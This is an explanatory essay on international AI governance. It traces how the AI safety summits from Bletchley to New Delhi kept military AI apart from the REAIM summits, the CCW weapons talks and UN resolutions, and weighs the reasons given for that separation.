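# Why the AI safety summits left out military AI, and whether they should have

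## The two sets of meetings and what each is for

In 2023 governments created two international forums on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea convened the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15–16 February to discuss how armed forces use AI. The United Kingdom convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November to discuss the most capable AI models. Delegates at Bletchley dealt only with civilian uses of those models, Boulanin notes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Both forums became series, and the division between them has largely lasted.

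For about a decade before 2023, diplomats discussed AI and security almost entirely as a question about autonomous weapons, and only at the expert meetings in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Two events outside diplomacy helped widen the subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal session on AI, at Britain's initiative. Speakers discussed civilian and military matters together, including disinformation, the use of commercial models to develop biological weapons, and AI in nuclear command and control. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right body and pointed to the CCW as the place for military AI.

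### Frontier AI, military AI and autonomous weapons

For the 2023 summit, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Because that standard rises as models improve, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may not count now.

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose. Boulanin lists command and control, logistics and maintenance, personnel management, the protection of civilians, and search and rescue. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that governments added intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence, training and peacekeeping when the UN secretary-general asked for their views.

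An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments still disagree about the details of this definition. In the 2025 talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in it, while most states wanted to drop it, and some argued that lethality depends on how a weapon is used. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to add that the weapon must also identify its targets, since a looser wording might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see interests behind the technical dispute, because the wording affects how many weapons a future agreement would cover.

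The three terms overlap because "frontier" describes what a model can do, "military" describes who uses it, and "autonomous weapon" describes what a machine does to a target. Suppose an army analyst uses a leading language model to summarize intelligence reports. The model is frontier AI and the analyst's use of it is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon because it neither selects nor attacks anything. A cheap drone that finds and strikes vehicles using a simple image classifier is an autonomous weapon, and therefore military AI, but it is not frontier AI.

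### The AI summits

A host government convenes each AI summit. The United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park, South Korea in Seoul, France (with India) in Paris, and India in New Delhi, on 16–20 February 2026 according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). Heads of government attend some sessions, but technology ministries do most of the organising. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the results of Bletchley together with the prime minister's office. In Switzerland, the next host, the department responsible for communications has led the preparations with support from the foreign ministry, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026). AI companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part.

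The summits produce non-binding declarations by governments and sometimes voluntary promises by companies. The practical aim at Bletchley was to plan tests of advanced models before and after release, out of concern that people might use a model to do harm or that a model might act against human intentions. The French organisers renamed their meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more of the programme to the benefits of AI, access to it and its environmental impact.

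### REAIM, the Political Declaration and the United Nations

REAIM began with the Dutch parliament, which in 2021 instructed its government to take a leading role in setting norms for military AI. The Dutch foreign ministry wanted to discuss all military uses of AI, to complement the weapons talks in Geneva. Foreign and defence ministries attend, along with military officers, technology and arms companies, academics and international organisations. The first summit, in The Hague, included plenary sessions, a wargame and product demonstrations. Governments there issued a non-binding "call to action".

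The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a text rather than a series of summits. The United States presented it in The Hague in February 2023, after working on it with a few other countries. The State Department's published version is dated 9 November 2023, one week after the Bletchley summit. Governments can endorse it publicly without taking on a legal duty.

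The CCW expert group is older than the REAIM summits and discusses only autonomous weapons, so the analyst with the language model falls outside its subject. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group to informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties to the convention set up a standing group of governmental experts. The participants are mostly diplomats, often from missions in Geneva. A session draws around 200 people, compared with 2,500 at the first REAIM summit. The group decides by consensus, which gives every state a veto.

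That rule shaped the latest result. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the report on its 2024–2026 work by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November the convention's 128 parties met to decide what should follow. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that most participating governments considered the existing laws of war insufficient for automated targeting, but that the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to the decision as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). It is still undecided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

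The UN General Assembly includes every member state and can act by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block it. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on 29 October 2026, three weeks before the consensus rule held up the Geneva conference. Løvold reads the resolution as support for international controls on AI weapons. Foreign ministries and their UN missions do most of this work. Austria has led the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored separate resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 resolution, states asked the secretary-general for a report on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. He published it in June 2025, and that December states agreed to hold three days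 of informal exchanges on his conclusions.

Governments have also kept civilian and military questions apart within the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms of two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses.

### The meetings since 2023

The next REAIM summit will be in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, a Kenyan Ministry of Defence press release of 25 October 2026. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) had reported in June that Kenya's technology envoy had announced the Nairobi summit on behalf of the defence minister. The next AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI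 Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The table's dates for the 2026 Geneva weapons talks come from *CCW Report*, a bulletin by the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will.

| Date | Track | Meeting or text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 February 2023 | Military | First REAIM summit, The Hague (Netherlands and South Korea) | Boulanin |
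| 6–10 March and 15–19 May 2023 | Military | CCW expert group, Geneva | Boulanin |
| 18 July 2023 | Both | First formal UN Security Council session on AI, New York | Boulanin |
| 1 November 2023 | Military | General Assembly committee approves first resolution on autonomous weapons, New York | Boulanin |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI summits | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park (United Kingdom) | Boulanin |
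| 9 November 2023 | Military | Published text of the Political Declaration (United States) | Bruun and colleagues |
| 2024 | Military | CCW expert group begins a three-year mandate, Geneva | Bruun and colleagues |
| May 2024 | AI summits | AI Seoul Summit (South Korea) | Bruun and colleagues |
| 9 September 2024 | Military | Second REAIM summit opens, Seoul (South Korea) | Bruun and colleagues |
| 24 December 2024 | Military | First General Assembly resolution on military AI | Bruun and colleagues |
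| 10–11 February 2025 | AI summits | AI Action Summit, Paris (France, with India) | Bruun and colleagues |
| March and September 2025 | Military | CCW expert group, Geneva | Bruun and colleagues |
| 12–13 May 2025 | Military | General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons, New York | Bruun and colleagues |
| 1 December 2025 | Military | Second General Assembly resolution on military AI | Bruun and colleagues |
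| February 2026 | Military | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña (Spain) | Etyang |
| 16–20 February 2026 | AI summits | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi (India) | Rediff |
| 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026 | Military | CCW expert group, Geneva | Reaching Critical Will |
| June 2026 (as scheduled) | Military | General Assembly's informal exchanges on military AI, Geneva | Bruun and colleagues |
| 16–20 November 2026 (ended on the 21st) | Military | Seventh CCW Review Conference, Geneva | Reaching Critical Will; Løvold |
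| 14–15 April 2027 | Military | Fourth REAIM summit, Nairobi (Kenya) | Kenya's Ministry of Defence |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summits | Geneva AI Summit (Switzerland) | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |
| 2027–2028 | Military | CCW expert group drafts an instrument, Geneva | JURIST |

The two tracks have overlapped in time and place but remained separate. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, a General Assembly committee in New York approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons. South Korea hosted a summit from each series in Seoul in 2024, four months apart. Both series met in February 2026, on different continents, after Spain's REAIM summit was postponed from September 2025.

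### Binding and non-binding texts

A treaty, or a protocol added to one, legally binds the states that join it. A declaration or call to action is only a promise, so a government that endorses one and then ignores it breaks no law. The AI summ
declarations, the REAIM call to action, the Political Declaration and the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI are all non-binding. Of the forums described here, only the CCW group is currently doing work that could end in a binding protocol.

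Non-binding texts can still lead to further work. The call to action in The Hague led to a Global Commission on military AI, which published its recommendations in September 2025. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there, a government body that tests advanced models. At Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to write frameworks for finding and reducing severe risks from their models.

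A voluntary text can also accompany a binding one. The European Union's AI Act is law, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary guide to complying with it. Major developers had already begun to examine several of the risks the code covers, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons, but each used its own method. The code gave them a common one, and most of the large Western companies had signed it by January 2026.

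Governments bargain over non-binding wording as if it will count later. In 2023 the chair of the CCW group proposed a passage calling for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Boulanin reports that although the United States and the United Kingdom had adopted similar principles at home, both opposed the passage, arguing that existing humanitarian law contains no such requirement. In November 2026 Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the review conference.

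However, states can easily withdraw their endorsement. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the 2025 one. Bruun and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the change of administration. Follow-up is also voluntary. Some participants at the Paris summit complained that the programme gave AI companies no clear occasion to report on what they had promised in Seoul nine months earlier.

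## How Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi treated military AI

British officials kept military AI off the Bletchley programme through their definition of the summit's subject. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction paper last updated the day before the summit opened, sets out that definition. The paper does not explicitly rule out military use, and it never mentions armed forces.

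### How the British paper narrowed the subject

The officials defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, on any scale from one person to a nation or the whole world. This definition was broad enough to include war, such as an air strike that hit the wrong building because of a software error. But they limited the summit to the harms most likely to arise at the frontier of AI, along with a few from narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one task. Among these, they focused particularly on misuse and loss of control.

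The officials' examples of misuse involved a "bad actor" who uses AI to mount a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technology or interfere with critical systems. That term could include a government, but a few lines later the officials said one aim of the summit was to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors", which excludes governments. The organisers had in mind cases such as a terrorist group asking a model how to make a pathogen more contagious. The phrase does not cover a state weapons laboratory that asks the same model the same question, or an air force that uses the model to choose targets. Military use could still have come up under loss of control, for instance if a model advising commanders began to act against their intentions, but the officials gave no such example.

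The officials did explain why they left out the societal risks of misinformation, bias and mass automation. They credited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process with work on these risks. To avoid duplicating that work, they wrote, the summit should leave them to existing international processes and each country's own policy. They could easily have said the same of military AI, since the CCW expert group had been meeting for years and the first REAIM summit had taken place in The Hague that February, but they mentioned neither. They gave no reason for leaving out military AI, so one can only guess that the same reason applied.

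The UK Government repeated the "non-state" limit a week before the summit. Its press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* described the focus as misuse by non-state actors, with cyberattacks and the design of bioweapons as examples. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that terrorist groups could use AI to spread fear and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. One of the reports published with the speech drew on intelligence assessments, so the government was willing to discuss security. But it wanted to talk about private attackers who threaten states and their citizens, and left aside what states might do with the same models.

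### What delegates agreed and discussed at Bletchley

The 28 countries and the European Union that agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) did not adopt the British limit. They wrote of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" without saying whose misuse. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. Read literally, the declaration covers a government that misuses a frontier model.

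Texts that many governments must accept tend towards general wording, which may be the only reason the word is missing. The declaration also lists areas where AI was already in use: housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. It does not list defence, and it never mentions armed forces or war. It does contain a general promise to cooperate through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which could cover the military forums.

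The first day's discussions took place in eight roundtables, none of them about military AI. Four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK Government published the chairs' conclusions the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

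Participants in the misuse session, chaired by Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that models of the GPT-4 generation made it slightly easier for "less sophisticated bad actors" to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or by designing biological or chemical weapons. That description fits criminals and small groups better than armies, which employ their own specialists. The session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, came closest to the debate about autonomous weapons. Its participants concluded that "there are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". Diplomats in Geneva had spent years arguing about whether the decision to kill was one of them, but the session's summary does not mention it. Each summary is only a few bullet points long, so it shows what the chair thought worth recording, not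 everything that people said.

At least some delegates raised military use. The host's final statement, the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), reports that participants noted it as a "further risk", though it was "not the main subject of discussion on either day". It adds that Britain and other nations welcomed the REAIM summit in The Hague. Only two sentences of the ten-page document refer to military AI.

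British officials placed them in a passage about current harms, next to crime, election disinformation and bias, rather than in the passage about misuse and loss of control at the frontier. They treated military AI as a present-day problem that another forum was handling. The same statement lists eight more ambitious policies for later summits to take up, including legally binding rules and a requirement that developers prove models safe before deploying them, but none of the eight concerns armed forces. Boulanin's description of Bletchley as a meeting about civilian uses is therefore right about the programme and the declaration, though delegates evidently went a little beyond civilian uses in their discussions.

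Sunak's best-known comment at the summit used nuclear war as a measure of how bad AI risks could get, so it is not another exception. As quoted in McElroy (2023), he said there was a case that AI might pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", and added that people in the industry disagreed. The Daily Herald reported nearly the same wording. He took the comparison from a statement by AI experts, quoted in his speech a week earlier, that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The title of McElroy's article, *Rishi Sunak warns on Terminator AI threat to nuclear systems*, suggests that he discussed AI in the control of nuclear weapons, but neither remark was about nuclear forces using AI.

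### Harris's announcement in London

On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about military AI at the American embassy in London. According to the White House transcript, she said that she would attend Sunak's summit the next day and that this speech would address American policy on AI "more broadly."

She announced a US AI Safety Institute to set standards for testing models intended for public use. In the same speech, she said that 30 countries had joined the principles for military AI that the United States had presented that February (the Political Declaration), and she called on others to follow.

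Harris also questioned Bletchley's narrow definition of safety. She argued that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to harms that individuals already suffer. Her examples of individual harm were a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and a father imprisoned after facial recognition misidentifies him. Her examples of threats to humanity were AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons. She did not include military AI in either group. She raised it later, while explaining how the United States was applying international rules to AI, and so presented it as an area where her government was already leading.

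The speech shows that the United States was willing to publicise its work on military AI on the day of the summit, a short distance away, but not why she chose the embassy. She may have wanted to keep the subject out of Sunak's meeting, or simply to make an American announcement on American premises.

### Seoul: weapons of mass destruction, but only in other hands

In Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, governments addressed weapons directly. They produced a leaders' declaration with an annex on safety science, and a longer ministerial statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) contains all three documents.

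In their Seoul statement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The limit to non-state actors had been the host's own wording at Bletchley, but at Seoul it was part of a text they had all agreed. It applies only to this risk, and elsewhere in the statement they wrote of misuse in general terms. But for the most dangerous weapons they discussed, they described the problem as non-state actors getting hold of them.

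The following sentence does refer to states, as having legal duties. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, and with international human rights law. The two treaties bind governments, so a state that used a model to build a nerve agent would break a rule the ministers had just endorsed. The ministers did not name international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and is the basis of nearly every discussion of military AI. Their list is open, since it begins with "such as", but the examples fit a text about civilian technology.

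A second limit is less conspicuous. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and leaders used almost the same phrase about the work of safety institutes. This wording covers a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to, but apparently not a model that a defence ministry develops for itself and keeps secret. Whether it covers a commercial model that an army buys is unclear, because the model is on the market but the army's version and its use may be classified.

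Other passages were broad enough to cover military use. The ministers called it imperative to guard against the full range of AI risks. They suggested that assessments of a model should consider its foreseeable uses and the larger system it might be built into, and a weapon is one such system. But when they described AI's benefits for the public sector, they mentioned administration, welfare, education and health care, and left out defence. The leaders' declaration has a long list of other international efforts to work with, including the UN and its bodies, the G7, the G20 and the OECD. It leaves out REAIM, although South Korea was hosting both the REAIM and AI safety summits that year.

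Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that companies at Seoul promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds for the most severe threats, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. None of these commitments depends on whether the buyer is a hospital or an army. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the French developer Mistral AI among the original signatories. Mistral agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, where it also moved into defence.

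### Paris: a defence event and a declaration on weapons

The claim that the AI summits left out military AI needs the most qualification for Paris. On 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit, the French defence ministry invited military delegations, manufacturers, diplomats and researchers to an afternoon of "Military Talks" at the École Militaire, while the summit itself met at the Grand Palais. According to the French Ministry of Defence's *AI Action Summit*, the programme opened with a session on AI on the battlefield, followed by a conversation between Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for adapting the alliance's forces, and Bertrand Rondepierre, the head of France's military AI agency. The programme also included an industry exhibition.

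One of the four round tables was titled "Frontier AI in Defence: Opportunities and Risks". Vincent Boulanin, whose account of Bletchley appears above, moderated it. The session lasted only fifty minutes and ran at the same time as another on energy-efficient AI and responsibility. Still, the host government's defence ministry had put frontier AI and military AI together in a programme bearing the summit's name, whereas at Bletchley they had been separate subjects.

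Press coverage suggests that the opportunities received plenty of attention. Khatsenkova (2025), in *Military community gathers in Paris to discuss how AI is impacting conflict*, quotes Vandier as saying that Ukraine shows armed forces die if they do not adapt fast enough. She also reports that many arms producers are reluctant to share the data that military AI needs. Christophe Meyer, the chief technology officer of cortAIx Labs, told the press that he and his colleagues could not share sovereign data as they liked. On the same day, Mistral and the German defence company Helsing announced that they would develop AI systems together for European defence, and Khatsenkova described the summit as a catalyst for military cooperation in the EU. Mistral had therefore made safety promises at one AI summit and announced military work during the next. A developer can follow a safety framework and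 still sell to armies, but the announcement shows that the summits' division of labour could keep little of military AI outside them.

France also used the occasion to publish a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, France's submission for the UN secretary-general's report on military AI, describes the declaration's central promise. Supporting governments undertake not to authorise a life-or-death decision by an autonomous weapon that operates entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The submission lists 28 supporting countries, while an account from just after the summit lists 26, mostly European. Either some joined later or the two counts were made differently.

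The declaration's promise covers only weapons operating *completely* outside human control, which is narrower than its admirers sometimes suggest. In July 2026 French deputies adopted an amendment that inserted a reference to the declaration into a draft resolution calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Amendement N° AE2* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026) says that the signatories had promised never to use lethal autonomous weapons, but the sentence it then quotes has the narrower wording. For example, an officer might launch a drone into a defined area with instructions to find and destroy tanks. The drone is an autonomous weapon because it picks its own targets, but the officer chose the area and the mission and answers to a chain of command. A government could deploy that drone and say that it had kept its promise.

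Saintoul and his colleagues also quote a second, wider promise, that signatories will ensure humans remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI throughout the military domain. Unlike the promise about weapons, this would cover an intelligence analyst using a language model, but it does not specify what remaining responsible would require in her case.

French officials were also more willing than the British had been to treat governments as a source of danger. In their UN submission, they warned that competition over AI could lead to an arms race, made worse by the technology's mix of civilian and military uses, and that armed groups could turn commercial products into weapons. At Bletchley, the British had stressed only the danger from armed groups. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the UN had asked for views on military AI and the British paper was introducing a summit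 on something else.

In *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Romansky, an analyst there who spoke at the Military Talks, says that Paris "broke status quo" by addressing military uses directly, although the summit was mainly about civilian AI. She also points out that neither the weapons declaration nor the main summit statement set up any immediate governance measures. She seems right on both counts, but the French kept the subject separate from the main summit. They put it in a different building, under a different ministry, with its own text that governments could refuse while signing the main one. Romansky counts 60 signatories to the main statement, and most of them refused the weapons declaration.

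Britain did not sign that statement, partly because it thought the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* takes this quote from a government spokesperson from The Guardian. The remark is more likely a continuation of Britain's 2023 position than a request to discuss military AI, since the spokesperson was talking about the threat AI poses to national security, not about how armed forces use AI.

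### The move away from safety, and New Delhi

Governments gave military AI little attention at the summits, and over time they also focused less on safety. Four of Bletchley's five objectives were about understanding and reducing the risks of frontier AI, and the fifth was to showcase what safe AI could do for the world. At Seoul, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, and ministers gave each its own part of their statement. In the part on innovation, they committed to help small companies obtain AI resources and to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and they encouraged low-power chips and efficient data centres.

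Paris moved further away from safety. The main statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, based governments' work on science, "solutions" with an emphasis on open models, and policy standards, and it listed safety as one of several qualities of good AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that leaders preferred to talk about accelerating progress. Many of the civil society groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley were extremely disappointed. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The analysis also notes that some side events dealt with the new risks of frontier AI, especially loss of control. Loss of control had been one of Bletchley's two main subjects, but in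 Paris it was discussed in side events, as military AI was.

The agenda widened after Bletchley, but this did little to bring in military AI, which suggests that Bletchley's narrow programme was not the only reason it had been left out. At Seoul, governments added education, small businesses and the environment, but not defence. At Paris, the French gave defence its own afternoon, much of it about adopting AI faster. Military AI had been mentioned in passing at Bletchley as a risk. By Paris it was also seen as an industrial opportunity, which suited the mood of the summit better than a debate about restraint would have.

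The documents from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris support a conclusion only about those three meetings. Whether the pattern continued at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 depends on that summit's own declaration and programme. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), a news report from July, says that Prime Minister Narendra Modi handed the series over to the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, and gives the themes of the next summit as human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI.

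The Swiss minister in charge of communications, Albert Rösti, gave more detail that month. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he wants the Geneva summit to give everyone a part in AI, including developing countries, and to link rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. Speaking for about forty countries, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats to take seriously. The remarks La Télé reports do not mention armed forces. But he was addressing the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly has limited to non-military uses, so the omission is weak evidence of what Switzerland will allow onto its own agenda in June 2027.

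## The case for keeping military use out of the summits

British officials gave no reason in the summit's papers for leaving out military AI, so the arguments for leaving it out have to come from other sources. A British MP expected China's presence to rule out any discussion of military AI, and added that talks on autonomous weapons were already stuck. A Washington analyst thought a quarrel with China over cybersecurity would have been out of place at the summit. European officials, explaining their own laws, argued that defence is a matter for other laws and institutions. An American ambassador hoped talks on civilian AI would prepare the way for talks on military use. A group of researchers, who were not writing about the summits, wants a barrier between civilian and military AI work for the sake of civilian science.

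### Keeping China at the table

Darren Jones, a Labour MP, made the diplomatic argument in *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*, an August 2023 column for the technology news site UKTN. If China came, he wrote, "the military aspect will be off the agenda", because of tension between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy. He thought China should come. If it stayed away, he expected some discussion of military AI, but probably an inconclusive one.

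Jones made a prediction and did not say that the organisers should leave military AI out, but comparing the two summits he imagined gives a reason to do so. A summit without China would have an inconclusive discussion of military AI and produce a plan for frontier AI that one of the two leading AI powers had no part in. If China attended, delegates would lose only that discussion. If Jones was right about both summits, little was lost by leaving out military AI.

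Michael Frank, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made a similar point after the summit in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. He noticed that delegates seemed to discuss cyberattacks only as a threat from non-state actors, while many people in Washington who worked on AI and cybersecurity regarded China as a major concern. Because the British had worked to invite China, he thought it would be "incongruous" for the conversation to become an argument between rivals. His reasoning about cybersecurity applies at least as well to military AI.

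Frank expected biological weapons to be an easier topic than military AI. Almost every country at Bletchley belonged to the treaty that bans them (Israel was an exception), so delegates could discuss how to stop a model from helping to make one without asking any government to give up something it openly wanted. No such treaty covers military AI, and many of the governments at Bletchley wanted more of it.

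The nearest thing to an official version of this argument is that diplomats should learn to work together on civilian AI, the easier subject, before they try military AI. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on civilian AI without a vote, with the backing of more than 120 other states. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the US ambassador hoped the negotiations would be a model for later talks on other subjects, including military use.

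They did move on to military AI that December, when the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject. But the United States voted against the second resolution in 2025, so it did not follow the path the ambassador had described.

The diplomatic argument assumes that Chinese officials would be unwilling to discuss military AI with the other summit participants, or that discussing it would spoil the rest of the summit. Jones was making an informed guess about this, and Frank's remark was only about cybersecurity. China takes part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so the subject alone does not keep its diplomats away. It may still matter whether they expect a technical discussion or a public quarrel with the United States.

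### The deadlock over autonomous weapons

Jones also saw the UN deadlock over autonomous weapons as a sign that global consensus on military AI was unlikely. A new forum would not change that if the same governments sent delegates with the same instructions.

The details of the Geneva talks support him. Bruun and colleagues report that after more than ten years of talks, governments in the CCW expert group agreed on some core principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2025 most also accepted the chair's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal meaning. Austria and Pakistan said humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States said control and judgment are useful ways to comply with the law but not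 duties in themselves. India and Israel worried that the phrase left it unclear whether control was necessary during design, deployment and use alike.

The Bletchley summit lasted two days, and delegates spent the first in eight roundtables on other subjects. If the British had added a ninth on military AI, delegates might well have started the same argument and left before finishing it.

Governments also tend to hold back in one forum while they wait for another. Bruun and colleagues found that this happened in 2025, when 96 states attended consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Neither the consultations nor that year's General Assembly resolution led to concrete steps, apparently because states were waiting for the Geneva group to finish its work in 2026. Most states still thought Geneva was the best place to discuss the subject and wanted the New York talks to complement it.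 States could have been just as cautious at a summit if the host had put autonomous weapons on the programme.

Broader talks on military AI have not made agreement much easier. In June 2026, states held their first informal UN exchanges on the subject, in Geneva, and considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that they reached no consensus and that Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says the exchanges could be the start of a permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

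However, the AI summits avoid two difficulties of the Geneva weapons talks, where any state can block a decision and governments are arguing about whether to make binding law. At a summit, a government that dislikes a declaration can refuse to endorse it, as Britain and the United States did in Paris while some sixty others signed. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026 signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Some governments might likewise have refused to sign a Bletchley declaration with a military paragraph. That would have been disappointing, particularly if the two leading AI powers were among them, but the other governments could still have reached an agreement.

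The deadlock in the UN talks is also mainly about weapons that choose and attack targets. Summit delegates could have discussed how armies use language models for planning or intelligence without first defining autonomous weapons. Jones also wrote that Britain had itself blocked the UN talks at some stages. If so, British officials could hardly have cited the deadlock as an obstacle created by other governments.

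### Whether the right people were in the room

An agreement on military AI is of little use if the people who make it cannot carry it out. Technology ministries did most of the organising for the AI summits, and company executives attended. A science minister cannot promise how an air force will choose its targets. Defence officials can hardly describe a secret system in front of foreign delegates and company executives. Defence ministries have military lawyers who know the laws of war and staff cleared to see how the systems perform.

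European legislators made the closest official argument to this one in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction. They called public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. For national security, they added a practical reason, the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work. ECNL (2022), a briefing by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, traced the argument about international law to a compromise text that Slovenia drafted while chairing the EU's Council. European officials had therefore made this argument well before Bletchley, though about the scope of a law rather than a summit's agenda. British officials did not use it in their introduction to the summit.

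That argument supports including defence officials in any discussion of military AI, but it doesn't justify leaving out the people who came to Bletchley, who knew more about how AI models fail. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that armed forces around the world worry about lacking the AI expertise to update their doctrine and rules. The failures the paper describes are familiar to civilian researchers. A targeting model trained on forest scenes may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and a model that advises commanders may get worse over time without its operators noticing.

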